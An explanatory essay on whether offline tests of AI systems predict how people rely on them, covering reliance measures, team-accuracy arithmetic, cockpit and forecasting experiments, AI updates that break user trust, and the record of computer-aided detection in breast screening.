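# Whether offline evaluation of AI systems predicts how people rely on them in use

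## What offline tests measure and what reliance is

Offline evaluation means testing an AI system on past or simulated cases, where its output affects no real decision. For example, a company that makes software for reading mammograms can run it on thousands of stored images from women whose later diagnoses are on file. The share of images the software reads correctly, with no person using it, is its standalone accuracy.

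Many AI systems advise a radiologist, a judge or a nurse, who makes the final decision and may ignore the advice. Reliance means letting the AI's output shape one's decision, and it can go wrong even when the AI is good. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that in many experiments, people advised by an AI have done worse than the AI would have done alone. So a high offline score does not establish how well the decisions will turn out, and it may not even indicate whether people will use the tool.

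### The ladder of tests

Developers and hospitals can test an AI system in several ways. The differences that matter here are whether a real person sees the AI's output when making a decision and whether that decision has consequences for anyone.

| Test | What happens | Does a person decide with the AI? | Does the decision have consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The AI answers a fixed set of questions with known answers | No | No |
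| Retrospective validation | The AI runs on stored records of past cases | No | No |
| Simulated users | A program, often a second language model, plays the person who asks for advice | No | No |
| Reader study | Clinicians judge past cases with and without the AI | Yes | No |
| Shadow mode | The AI runs on live cases while its output stays hidden | No: people decide without seeing it | Yes, but the AI has no part in it |
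| Live trial | People use the tool on real cases, often against a comparison group without it | Yes | Yes |

Simulated users came into use mostly because of chatbots. A chatbot's answers depend on what the user types, so a fixed list of questions misses part of the task. Testers therefore have a second model play the user, such as a patient with a given set of symptoms. The test then includes a conversation but still involves no real user, and people may not describe their symptoms the way the model does.

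Shadow mode is also called a "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" or "shadow evaluation", according to McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial intelligence in context*. It tests a tool on the cases it will handle in use. Stored records may lack the current mix of patients, the variation between scanners and the habits of the clinic, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains. *The silent trial* describes a model for spotting obstructed kidneys in infants whose AUC (the chance that it ranks a random affected child above a random unaffected one) fell from 0.90 offline to 0.50, no better than chance, on live patients. Its developers then traced the causes and brought the AUC back to between 0.85 and 0.91. A tool's standalone accuracy can therefore fall on live patients even before anyone has looked at its output.

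But shadow mode cannot show how people would use a system's output, because they never see it. In the study *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers in Britain's National Health Service ran a chest X-ray system this way, hiding its output from radiologists. They counted it as a safety advantage that the AI could not bias anyone's reading, and it was one for patients, but it also kept the study from measuring how radiologists would have used the output.

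These tests therefore do not get steadily closer to real use. A reader study shows how people respond to the AI, but without real stakes, and shadow mode runs in the live setting but leaves out that response. Only a live trial shows how people respond when the stakes are real, and few medical tools get that far. *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues searched trial registers and the medical literature for all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared up to December 5, 2025. They could link 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and found that researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness. Some hospitals will have run trials that they never registered or published, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. Still, for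 most devices, a buyer who wants to predict how staff will use the tool has little more than offline results to go on.

### Adoption, adherence and appropriate reliance

Reliance on an AI system can mean at least three things. Adoption is whether people open or consult the tool. Adherence is whether their final decision follows its advice, right or wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor who opens a tool for every patient and accepts whatever it suggests has full adoption and full adherence, but she isn't relying on it appropriately, because she would also follow its wrong advice.

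Adherence alone is a poor measure of decision quality. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give an example with ten yes-or-no decisions and an AI that is right on seven of them. Suppose a person follows 70% of the advice. If she follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. If she instead overrides three correct recommendations, only four decisions are right. If she cannot tell good advice from bad and follows 70% of each, she can expect to be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% if she had accepted everything.

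Reliance is also different from trust, which is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Questionnaires about trust, or about willingness to use a tool again, are cheap and common, but they only partly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's stated reliance on an AI and their tendency to follow its recommendations was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Staff reports of liking a tool in a pilot are therefore weak evidence of how they will use it.

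### Four outcomes when the person decides first

To tell whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. Laboratory studies usually have people answer alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. Schemmer and colleagues define four outcomes for when the person's first answer differs from the advice.

| Person's first answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
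|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |

Over-reliance here means that a person follows wrong AI advice when they would have been right alone. Under-reliance means that they reject correct advice when they would have been wrong alone.

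Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated aid's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the aid fails to flag. People often use the term interchangeably with over-reliance, but over-reliance is an outcome and automation bias is one possible cause. Another is a reasonable belief that the AI is usually right. The tendency to miss what the aid fails to flag matters for any tool that raises alerts. For example, a radiologist who passes over a tumour because the software marked nothing has relied on the absence of an alert.

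The table leaves out every case in which the person and the AI agree from the start. If a doctor and the AI both judge a scan to be clear and the doctor signs it off as clear, the record looks the same whether she weighed the AI's output or never read it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases for this reason. They are common. If a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, an AI does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree in 74% of cases even if the person never reads the AI's advice. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that doctors' decisions matched the AI's about three times out of four, even if no doctor had relied on it.

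Not all researchers count this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used an older scheme based only on the advice and the final answer. Under that scheme, a person who was already wrong and then saw equally wrong advice counts as over-reliant, even though the advice didn't change their answer. Over-reliance rates from different studies therefore often can't be compared.

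Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people recruited online, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The AI was 86% accurate on its usual test data, but the researchers picked reviews so that its advice was right exactly half the time, and they gave participants no accuracy figure. When the AI gave no explanations, participants whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time, and those whose first answer was right kept it despite wrong advice 71.9% of the time.

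People kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time, which the researchers read as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But this means people abandoned right answers 28.1% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which they abandoned wrong ones. They seem to have switched in a bit more than a quarter of disagreements whether or not the advice was correct, which looks more like a general reluctance to change their minds than discernment. When the AI's advice came with the influential words highlighted, people switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, so that group may have shown a little discernment.

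Guo and colleagues object to this way of labelling outcomes because it judges decisions in hindsight. Suppose a doctor knows that an AI is right on 95% of cases like the one in front of her and that she is right on 80%. If she follows the AI and it is wrong, her decision is labelled over-reliance, even though following it was the better choice. Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and splitting the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it on the wrong cases. Someone who follows the AI too rarely may only need to hear how accurate it is, while someone who follows it on the wrong cases needs help in judging each one. The objection seems right about blame, but it matters less for predicting results, since a wrong diagnosis harms the patient however sensible the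 decision was.

Schoeffer and colleagues note that in much real work people don't record their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, because the advice arrives with the case. Asking them to do so in an experiment may change their behaviour, since people tend to anchor on answers they have already committed to. The experiment could then understate how readily people follow advice at work.

### Team accuracy

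The four outcomes lead to a formula for team accuracy, which is how often the final decision is right when a person decides with the AI. The formula requires that there be only two possible answers, so that exactly one of them is right when the person and the AI disagree. It also requires that the person never change an answer that the AI agrees with.

Every case then falls into one of four groups. Where both are right, the final decision is right. Where both are wrong, it is wrong. Where the AI is right and the person wrong, the decision comes out right only if the person switches; call the chance of that *r*. Where the AI is wrong and the person right, it comes out right only if the person resists; call the chance of that *s*. Adding up the groups gives

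Team accuracy = P(both right) + P(AI right, person wrong) × *r* + P(AI wrong, person right) × *s*

Over-reliance lowers *s* and under-reliance lowers *r*. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone, her errors are independent of the AI's, and she uses one of two tools. The first AI is 90% accurate, and she responds to it well, with *r* and *s* both at 0.8. The second is 95% accurate, but she mostly ignores it, with *r* at 0.2 and *s* at 0.95.

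| | AI at 90%, *r* = 0.8, *s* = 0.8 | AI at 95%, *r* = 0.2, *s* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 76% |
| AI right, person wrong | 18% × 0.8 = 14.4% | 19% × 0.2 = 3.8% |
| AI wrong, person right | 8% × 0.8 = 6.4% | 4% × 0.95 = 3.8% |
| Team accuracy | 92.8% | 83.6% |

The team using the AI with half the error rate is about nine percentage points less accurate. With the weaker AI, the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. With the stronger AI, the team is 3.6 points more accurate than the person alone but more than eleven points less accurate than the AI alone, because she tends to ignore its advice. Improving the AI further would barely help, since at *r* = 0.2 even an AI that never made a mistake would raise team accuracy only to 84%. Improving the AI helps more when she does listen, but with *r* and *s* at 0.8, raising its standalone accuracy from 90% to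 95% still raises team accuracy by only 1.6 points.

These numbers are invented to show what is possible, but the formula does roughly fit real data from the hotel-review experiment, where people were 55.5% accurate alone and the AI was 50% accurate. With the measured switching rates, and assuming independent errors, the formula gives 54.3% accuracy for the group without explanations, against an actual 53.9%. It fits the group with explanations less well, giving 54.6% against an actual 56.3%. Perhaps some people changed answers that the AI had agreed with, or the errors were not independent.

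Independence is the example's weakest assumption, since a case that is hard for a doctor may well be hard for the software too. If the 90% AI erred only on cases that the person also got wrong, the first team's accuracy would drop from 92.8% to 88%, with *r* unchanged. To measure this overlap, testers need people's unaided answers on the same cases, which a standalone score does not include. The example also assumes only two possible answers, which may not hold. Participants in the study by von Felten and colleagues had to choose among a cold, influenza and dengue fever, so a person and an AI could disagree and both be wrong.

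The formula also assumes that the person uses the tool for every case. If she opens the first tool for only a quarter of her cases, and those cases are no different from the rest, her overall accuracy is 83.2%, slightly lower than with the tool she consults every time and mostly ignores.

So an offline test measures the AI's part of the formula but not *r* or *s*. Researchers can't borrow those values from another study with much confidence either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, far below the figure of about 70% in the hotel-review experiment. The two teams may have counted slightly differently, but a gap this large suggests that resistance to bad advice depends heavily on the task and setting.

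### Three versions of the question

The arithmetic allows *r* and *s* to vary with accuracy. People may notice that a tool is good and start to listen to it. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues (2024) in which people came to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-rely on poor automation. If that held generally, a standalone score would indirectly predict reliance, though not necessarily appropriate reliance, because listening to a tool more tends to raise *r* and lower *s*. The easiest version of the question to test is whether people open and follow more accurate tools more often.

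A hospital choosing between two products doesn't need to know how much staff will rely on either, as long as the one with the better offline score also leads to better decisions. The worked example shows that the higher-scoring product can lead to worse decisions, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real tools. If it rarely happens, buyers who go by standalone accuracy will usually choose the better product.

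The last version is whether the values of *r* and *s* measured in reader studies carry over to work. Reader studies put people into the test, so they can measure both values directly if the researchers also know what each reader would have decided alone. But a clinician in a reader study knows that no patient is waiting for the result, and often has more time and fewer interruptions than on an ordinary shift. Laboratory experiments are even further from the workplace. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. A reader study could accurately measure how well clinicians judge advice they have been asked to look at, and still fail to show how often they would look at it in ordinary work.

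## Laboratory studies of automated aids, from cockpits to forecasting tasks

By the 1990s, computers in airliners were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and detecting faults, and psychologists had begun to study how well people monitored them. In these experiments, and in later ones on forecasting and AI advice, researchers could hold an aid's accuracy fixed while changing other factors, such as how its errors were spread or whether people had seen them. People's reliance on the aid often changed with these factors.

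### Complacency: why people stop checking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people supervise an automated system and catch its failures. The system's reliability was constant for some people and varied for others. When people had other tasks to do at the same time, those supervising the constant system were substantially worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes than those supervising the variable one, a lapse the researchers called complacency. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of whether the system's reliability varied.

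A calculation shows why a careful person might behave this way. Suppose checking the aid takes time and attention worth $1 per case, and missing a failure costs $50. If the aid fails in 4% of cases, not checking costs an average of $2 per case, so she checks every case and, if her checks are perfect, catches every failure. The developer then improves the aid so that it fails in only 1% of cases. Not checking now costs an average of $0.50 per case, so she stops. The aid's standalone accuracy has risen from 96% to 99%, but the share of wrong final decisions has risen from zero to 1%. She is still better off by her own accounting, because her average cost per case has fallen from $1 to $0.50.

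Few people do this calculation explicitly, but it fits the effect of the other tasks. Someone with nothing else to do gives up almost nothing by checking, so checking is worthwhile even when failures are rare. The calculation also suggests how complacency could reinforce itself, since people judge how often an aid fails partly from the failures they notice, and someone who has stopped checking notices fewer. If an aid fails once in a hundred cases, even someone who checks all of her first 50 has about a 60% chance of seeing no failure.

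The 1993 experiment compared constant with variable reliability, though, rather than a good aid with a better one, so it only indirectly supports the idea that people check less when failures are rarer. The experiment by Dunning and colleagues, in which people over-relied on highly accurate automation, is more relevant. The 1993 result does show that people could be much worse at catching one aid's failures than another's, even if both aids had the same average failure rate offline.

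### Pilots who missed events and acted on a false alarm

Automation bias leads to omission errors, when people miss what the aid didn't flag, and commission errors, when they act on its wrong messages. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied both in professional pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. In simulated flights, some pilots missed events the automation failed to flag, and some acted on a false warning of an engine fire.

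Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. That comparison was not part of the experimental design, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The study gives little reason to think that telling staff they are responsible for the final decision will make them check an aid's output.

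When they described their decisions, pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for evaluations that rely on user interviews, because a pilot may sincerely report having checked a warning against the other instruments without having done so.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues divided 80 student volunteers into two groups on a basic flight simulator and gave one group an automated aid. The group with the aid had a far lower response rate than the group that relied only on its instruments. An aid can therefore make people less attentive, and testing the aid alone cannot reveal this effect. Adding a second person does not remove the problem, since researchers have documented both kinds of error in two-person crews.

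### Abandoning a better forecaster

In the cockpit studies, people relied too much on automation. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found people refusing to use a statistical model that forecast better than they did. In their first study, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and predicted the class percentiles of real business students. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each, a second saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

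The model was the better choice for every group. In the paid round it missed by an average of 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants, and would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. The researchers found the same effect in a study of 354 people who chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. They also found it in two online studies, of 410 and 1,036 people, who ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors on the airline task were nearly twice as large as the model's.

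Of the 741 people across all five studies who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. Even those people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study.

People seem to have judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked six exactly right.

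The effect was not always large. Among people in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. But the model was equally accurate in both groups, so its accuracy could not have predicted the difference.

### Why other experiments found the opposite

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. They had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise their guess. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

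Weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and revises to 153 has moved halfway, so the weight given to the advice is 50%. The average was 45% when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The results were similar for predicting song rankings (37% against 21%) and romantic attraction (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for scholars of decision-making, to predict the attraction result. On average, these researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

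The two sets of findings mostly don't conflict, because Logg and colleagues gave people no record of the algorithm's past performance, whereas the aversion in the 2015 studies appeared after people had watched the model make mistakes. Participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen those mistakes either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent.

The studies also differed in what people could choose instead of the algorithm. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from the 2015 paper without the performance feedback and had 403 people choose whose estimate would set their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgment.

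The measures also differ. The 2015 participants made a single choice that covered every paid forecast, which is closer to adoption, while weight on advice measures adherence case by case. A person who would never let a model make all her decisions might still adjust her own judgment partway towards its advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

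People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates. By the researchers' reckoning, participants should have adopted the advice outright, but they gave it an average weight of 34%.

Experience made people complacent in the cockpit but averse to the model in the forecasting studies. One likely reason is that the forecasting participants couldn't miss the model's errors, since almost every forecast is off by something and they saw the true result each time. A warning system can be right for hours, and a pilot who doesn't notice an omission may never learn of it. If this is correct, reliance depends on the errors people see, which may be very different from those measured in an offline test.

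### Updates that improve the AI and harm the team

With enough experience, people can learn where an AI tends to be wrong as well as how often, but that knowledge goes out of date when the developer changes the AI. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she accepts wrong predictions that the old version would not have made.

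They measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

Compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

In the doctor's case, suppose the new version's two errors per hundred patients are both on patients the old version got right. The score is then 93/95, or about 98%. Although this is high, both errors are in cases the doctor has stopped checking, so a developer needs to know more than the score.

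Bansal and colleagues tested the idea on workers hired online, who played a game of sorting objects into defective and not defective with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Players could instead press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The true labels were random, so nobody could get better at the task itself, but Marvin's errors followed a rule. For example, it might be wrong about all blue squares and right about everything else. Marvin was 80% accurate for the first 75 of the 150 objects, and then an update raised its accuracy to 85%.

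The payoffs show how much an update could cost a player who has learned the original rule and keeps using it. The last row shows the worst case, where all the new errors are on objects that the player trusts Marvin to get right.

| Per 100 objects | Marvin's accuracy | Advice the player accepts | Earnings | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 80 right, 0 wrong | $3.20 | 100% |
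| Update with no new errors | 85% | 80 right, 0 wrong | $3.20 | 100% |
| Update with 15 new errors | 85% | 65 right, 15 wrong | $0.20 | 85% |

A player who learned the new rule perfectly would earn $3.40, only 20 cents more than before the update. A single new error on a trusted object cancels this maximum gain, because the player loses the 4 cents and pays the 16-cent penalty.

In the experiment, team performance improved after updates that introduced no new errors. When an update did introduce new errors, teams performed worse than those whose AI had not changed, even though the updated AI was more accurate. Players had to relearn when to trust the AI, and their performance eventually settled again.

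Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary retraining produces such updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. One model of hospital deaths improved from an AUC of 0.68 to 0.77 but got only 40% of the cases its earlier version had got right. Across the six comparisons, this share, called compatibility, ranged from 40% to 76%. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic change, and a routine update to a mature product would probably cause fewer new errors.

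Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors during training, which, up to a point, lowers accuracy only slightly. *A Case for Backward Compatibility* applies one penalty for all users, and *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts it to each user, though the gains vary widely between users. Explaining an update to users might also help, but explanations have a mixed record. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, showed that explanations do not reliably improve team performance when the person and the AI are about equally accurate.

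Developers can compute compatibility offline from stored cases. They can therefore use offline testing to anticipate some problems with reliance, if they record which cases an AI gets wrong.

### When the less accurate AI is the better teammate

An AI's errors can matter more in some places than others even without an update. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who sees the AI's answer with its confidence and either accepts it or solves the case herself. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs *β*. Solving the case herself costs an extra *λ* in effort, and she is right with probability *a*. If the AI is right with probability *h*, the expected values are

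Accept: *h* − (1 − *h*)*β*

Solve: *a* − (1 − *a*)*β* − *λ*

She should accept whenever the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

*h* ≥ *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*)

Below that threshold she ignores the AI, so making it more accurate there is worth nothing unless the improvement carries it over the threshold.

Suppose AI A is right on 95% of the cases in a group that makes up 40% of the total, and on 70% of the rest. AI B is right on 95% of the cases in a group that makes up 60% of the total, and on 50% of the rest. Both report their confidence honestly. Setting *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5 gives the following results for a person who is always right and for one who is right 80% of the time.

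| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| **Person always right (threshold 0.75)** | | |
| Share of cases where she accepts | 40% | 60% |
| Team accuracy | 98% | 97% |
| Average value per case | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| **Person right 80% of the time (threshold 0.55)** | | |
| Share of cases where she accepts | 100% | 60% |
| Team accuracy | 80% | 89% |
| Average value per case | 0.60 | 0.58 |

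For the person who is always right, the less accurate AI, AI B, is better because it saves effort, although team accuracy drops by a point. For the fallible person, AI B raises team accuracy by nine points. AI A is just good enough on its harder cases that she accepts its answers to save work, while AI B's confidence on its harder cases is so low that she does them herself. That extra work makes AI B slightly worse for her overall, so "the best teammate" depends on whether the buyer cares only about accuracy or also about time.

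The theory is sound, but the evidence that developers can use it is weaker. Bansal and colleagues trained models on two artificial and four real datasets to maximise expected team value, and simulated a perfectly rational user instead of recruiting people. Expected value, calculated from the models' own confidence, usually rose, but the value of the actual decisions fell in all eight comparisons on real data. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the data found models that did better on actual decisions, but by no more than 0.007 on the real datasets.

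### How far students and short sessions limit the findings

Many of these experiments used students and online workers, and professionals might behave differently. This is a fairly weak objection to the findings on automation bias, because professional pilots made the same kinds of error as students. Algorithm aversion appeared both in laboratory samples with an average age in the low twenties and in online samples about ten years older, but neither group forecast for a living.

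Algorithm appreciation seems to depend more on who is deciding. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions and advice to 301 online workers and 70 national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'. The two groups may have differed in more than expertise, and 67 of the 70 professionals were men. Still, an experiment on novices could badly overestimate how much experts will use a new tool. Familiarity with the tool may matter more than expertise. Pilots, who over-relied, already knew the kind of automation they were using, while the security professionals knew almost nothing about the algorithm.

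Short sessions are a bigger limitation. Complacency took about 20 minutes to appear, so a ten-minute experiment would have missed it. Short sessions also force researchers to make failures common. If an aid fails once in a hundred cases, a session of 20 cases has an 82% chance of containing no failure for people to respond to. Marvin was therefore wrong on a fifth of its objects, and the AI in the hotel-review experiment was wrong half the time. If people check less when failures are rarer, these experiments probably underestimate over-reliance on very accurate tools.

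The sessions may also make relearning look too easy. Marvin's players got feedback after every object and could adjust to an update within minutes. The doctor in the readmission example would wait up to 30 days to find out whether each prediction was right, and she might follow the new version's errors for months before noticing a pattern.

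## Breast screening: two generations of detection software

Breast screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms, and radiologists check the images, called mammograms, for signs of cancer. If something looks suspicious, they recall the woman for more tests. Only about five women in a thousand have cancer, so a short experiment with a realistic mix of cases would include too few cancers. But screening programmes keep records on hundreds of thousands of women, and researchers have used these records to find out what happened when radiologists started working with detection software.

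Computer-aided detection, or CAD, spread through American clinics after 1998 because of promising offline results, but in routine use it did little or nothing to improve accuracy. Newer AI systems, which learn from large collections of mammograms, also did well offline, and radiologists using them in large European studies since 2021 have found more cancers.

These studies mostly report sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whose mammograms radiologists judge suspicious, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whose mammograms they judge clear. Radiologists can raise sensitivity just by recalling more women, which lowers specificity, so neither figure means much without the other.

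### What early studies of CAD promised

CAD software searches a mammogram for patterns typical of cancer, such as clusters of tiny calcium deposits, and marks each one. The radiologist is supposed to read the images first, then display the marks and look again at those places. Because the software is meant to catch what radiologists overlook, its makers set it to mark many places, and an average mammogram gets roughly two to four marks.

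The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998 after tests on stored images. A typical test uses mammograms that radiologists had passed as clear, from women whose cancer was diagnosed at a later screening. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) ran such a test on 115 cancers that radiologists had missed. The software marked 77% of them, and the researchers concluded that it could prevent that share of misses. That conclusion assumes that radiologists act on every correct mark, which means that *r* is 1 in the formula for team accuracy.

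Reader studies tested radiologists using the software and found smaller gains. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women who had been cleared at screening, 31 of whom developed cancer before their next screening. CAD raised average sensitivity from 32.2% to 42.1% but also raised the share of healthy women recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, a study of 100 sets of images, sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 84.3% among breast specialists and from 75.4% to 78.0% among trainees.

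Some researchers also tested CAD during actual screening by having the radiologist record a decision, look at the software's marks and then record a second decision. In the best-known study, Freer and Ulissey (2001) followed 12,860 women and found that CAD increased the number of cancers detected by about 20%. But this design can hardly show harm. If radiologists read less carefully because they know the software will check after them, their first decisions get worse, and CAD looks more useful because those decisions are the baseline.

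Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying extra for CAD in 2002. By 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms.

### What happened in routine practice

Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare them before and after. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied a later period, 2003 to 2009, when digital images had begun to replace film and many radiologists had used CAD for years. Their data covered 625,625 mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities.

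| | Fenton: seven facilities before CAD | Fenton: same facilities with CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

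In the earlier study, radiologists recalled nearly a third more women and did about 20% more biopsies after facilities introduced CAD, but found almost the same number of cancers. The rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. Inexperience with the software doesn't seem to explain these results, since they were similar when the researchers left out each facility's first three months of using CAD.

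In the later study, CAD no longer increased recalls, but it still brought no benefit. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, Lehman and colleagues found a sensitivity of 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it. The difference was statistically significant, but they advise caution because it comes from a subgroup, and the women screened with and without CAD may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

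CAD did better in a randomised trial in England. British programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, and Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, tested whether one radiologist with CAD could match them. Among 31,057 women, one reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and two readers found 87.7%, although the single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). The trial had no group with one reader working without CAD, so it can't show how much the software contributed. The software probably helped, since two readers usually find more cancers than one.

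### Why the marks helped so little

Most of the software's marks were false. In the 2003 reader study, it marked something on 73 of the 89 mammograms from women without cancer, so a mark was almost no help in judging whether a woman had cancer. Lehman and colleagues calculate that in clinical use, CAD would help find about one additional cancer per thousand women, even if it raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate. Radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find that one cancer.

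Radiologists in both American studies must have dismissed nearly all the marks. The software made between 200 and 400 marks per hundred women, but even at the seven facilities where recalls rose, they rose by only about three per hundred. A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of false marks in a row will find it hard to treat the next one as a real warning, and it may look much like the others. Dismissing marks was reasonable, but it meant radiologists would also dismiss many correct marks on cancers they had overlooked.

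Radiologists may also have relied on the absence of marks. In a reader study by Taplin and colleagues (2006), radiologists were significantly less likely to judge a visible growth without calcium deposits abnormal if CAD had not marked it. This is an omission error, like those the pilots made. Such reliance would also explain why the 107 radiologists found a smaller share of cancers when they used CAD.

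An invented example shows how the two effects could cancel out. Suppose a radiologist working alone would find 80 of 100 cancers. The software marks 15 of the 20 she would miss and 65 of the 80 she would find.

| | Cancers found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 80 |
| If she acts on every correct mark | 95 |
| If she acts on one in five of the marks on cancers she missed | 83 |
| If she also passes over one in five of the 15 unmarked cancers she would have found | 80 |

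The software could mark three quarters of a radiologist's missed cancers in a test on stored images and still not help her find more cancers than before.

Some offline studies anticipated these problems. Taplin and colleagues' study did, as did a large reader study with digital mammograms by Cole and colleagues (2014), which concluded that the marks did not influence radiologists overall. Lehman and colleagues then found much the same in clinics. These two offline studies measured how radiologists responded to the software, and they came closer to the clinical results than studies that only counted the cancers it marked. But both appeared after CAD had come into use, and most American clinics already had it by the time Cole and colleagues published.

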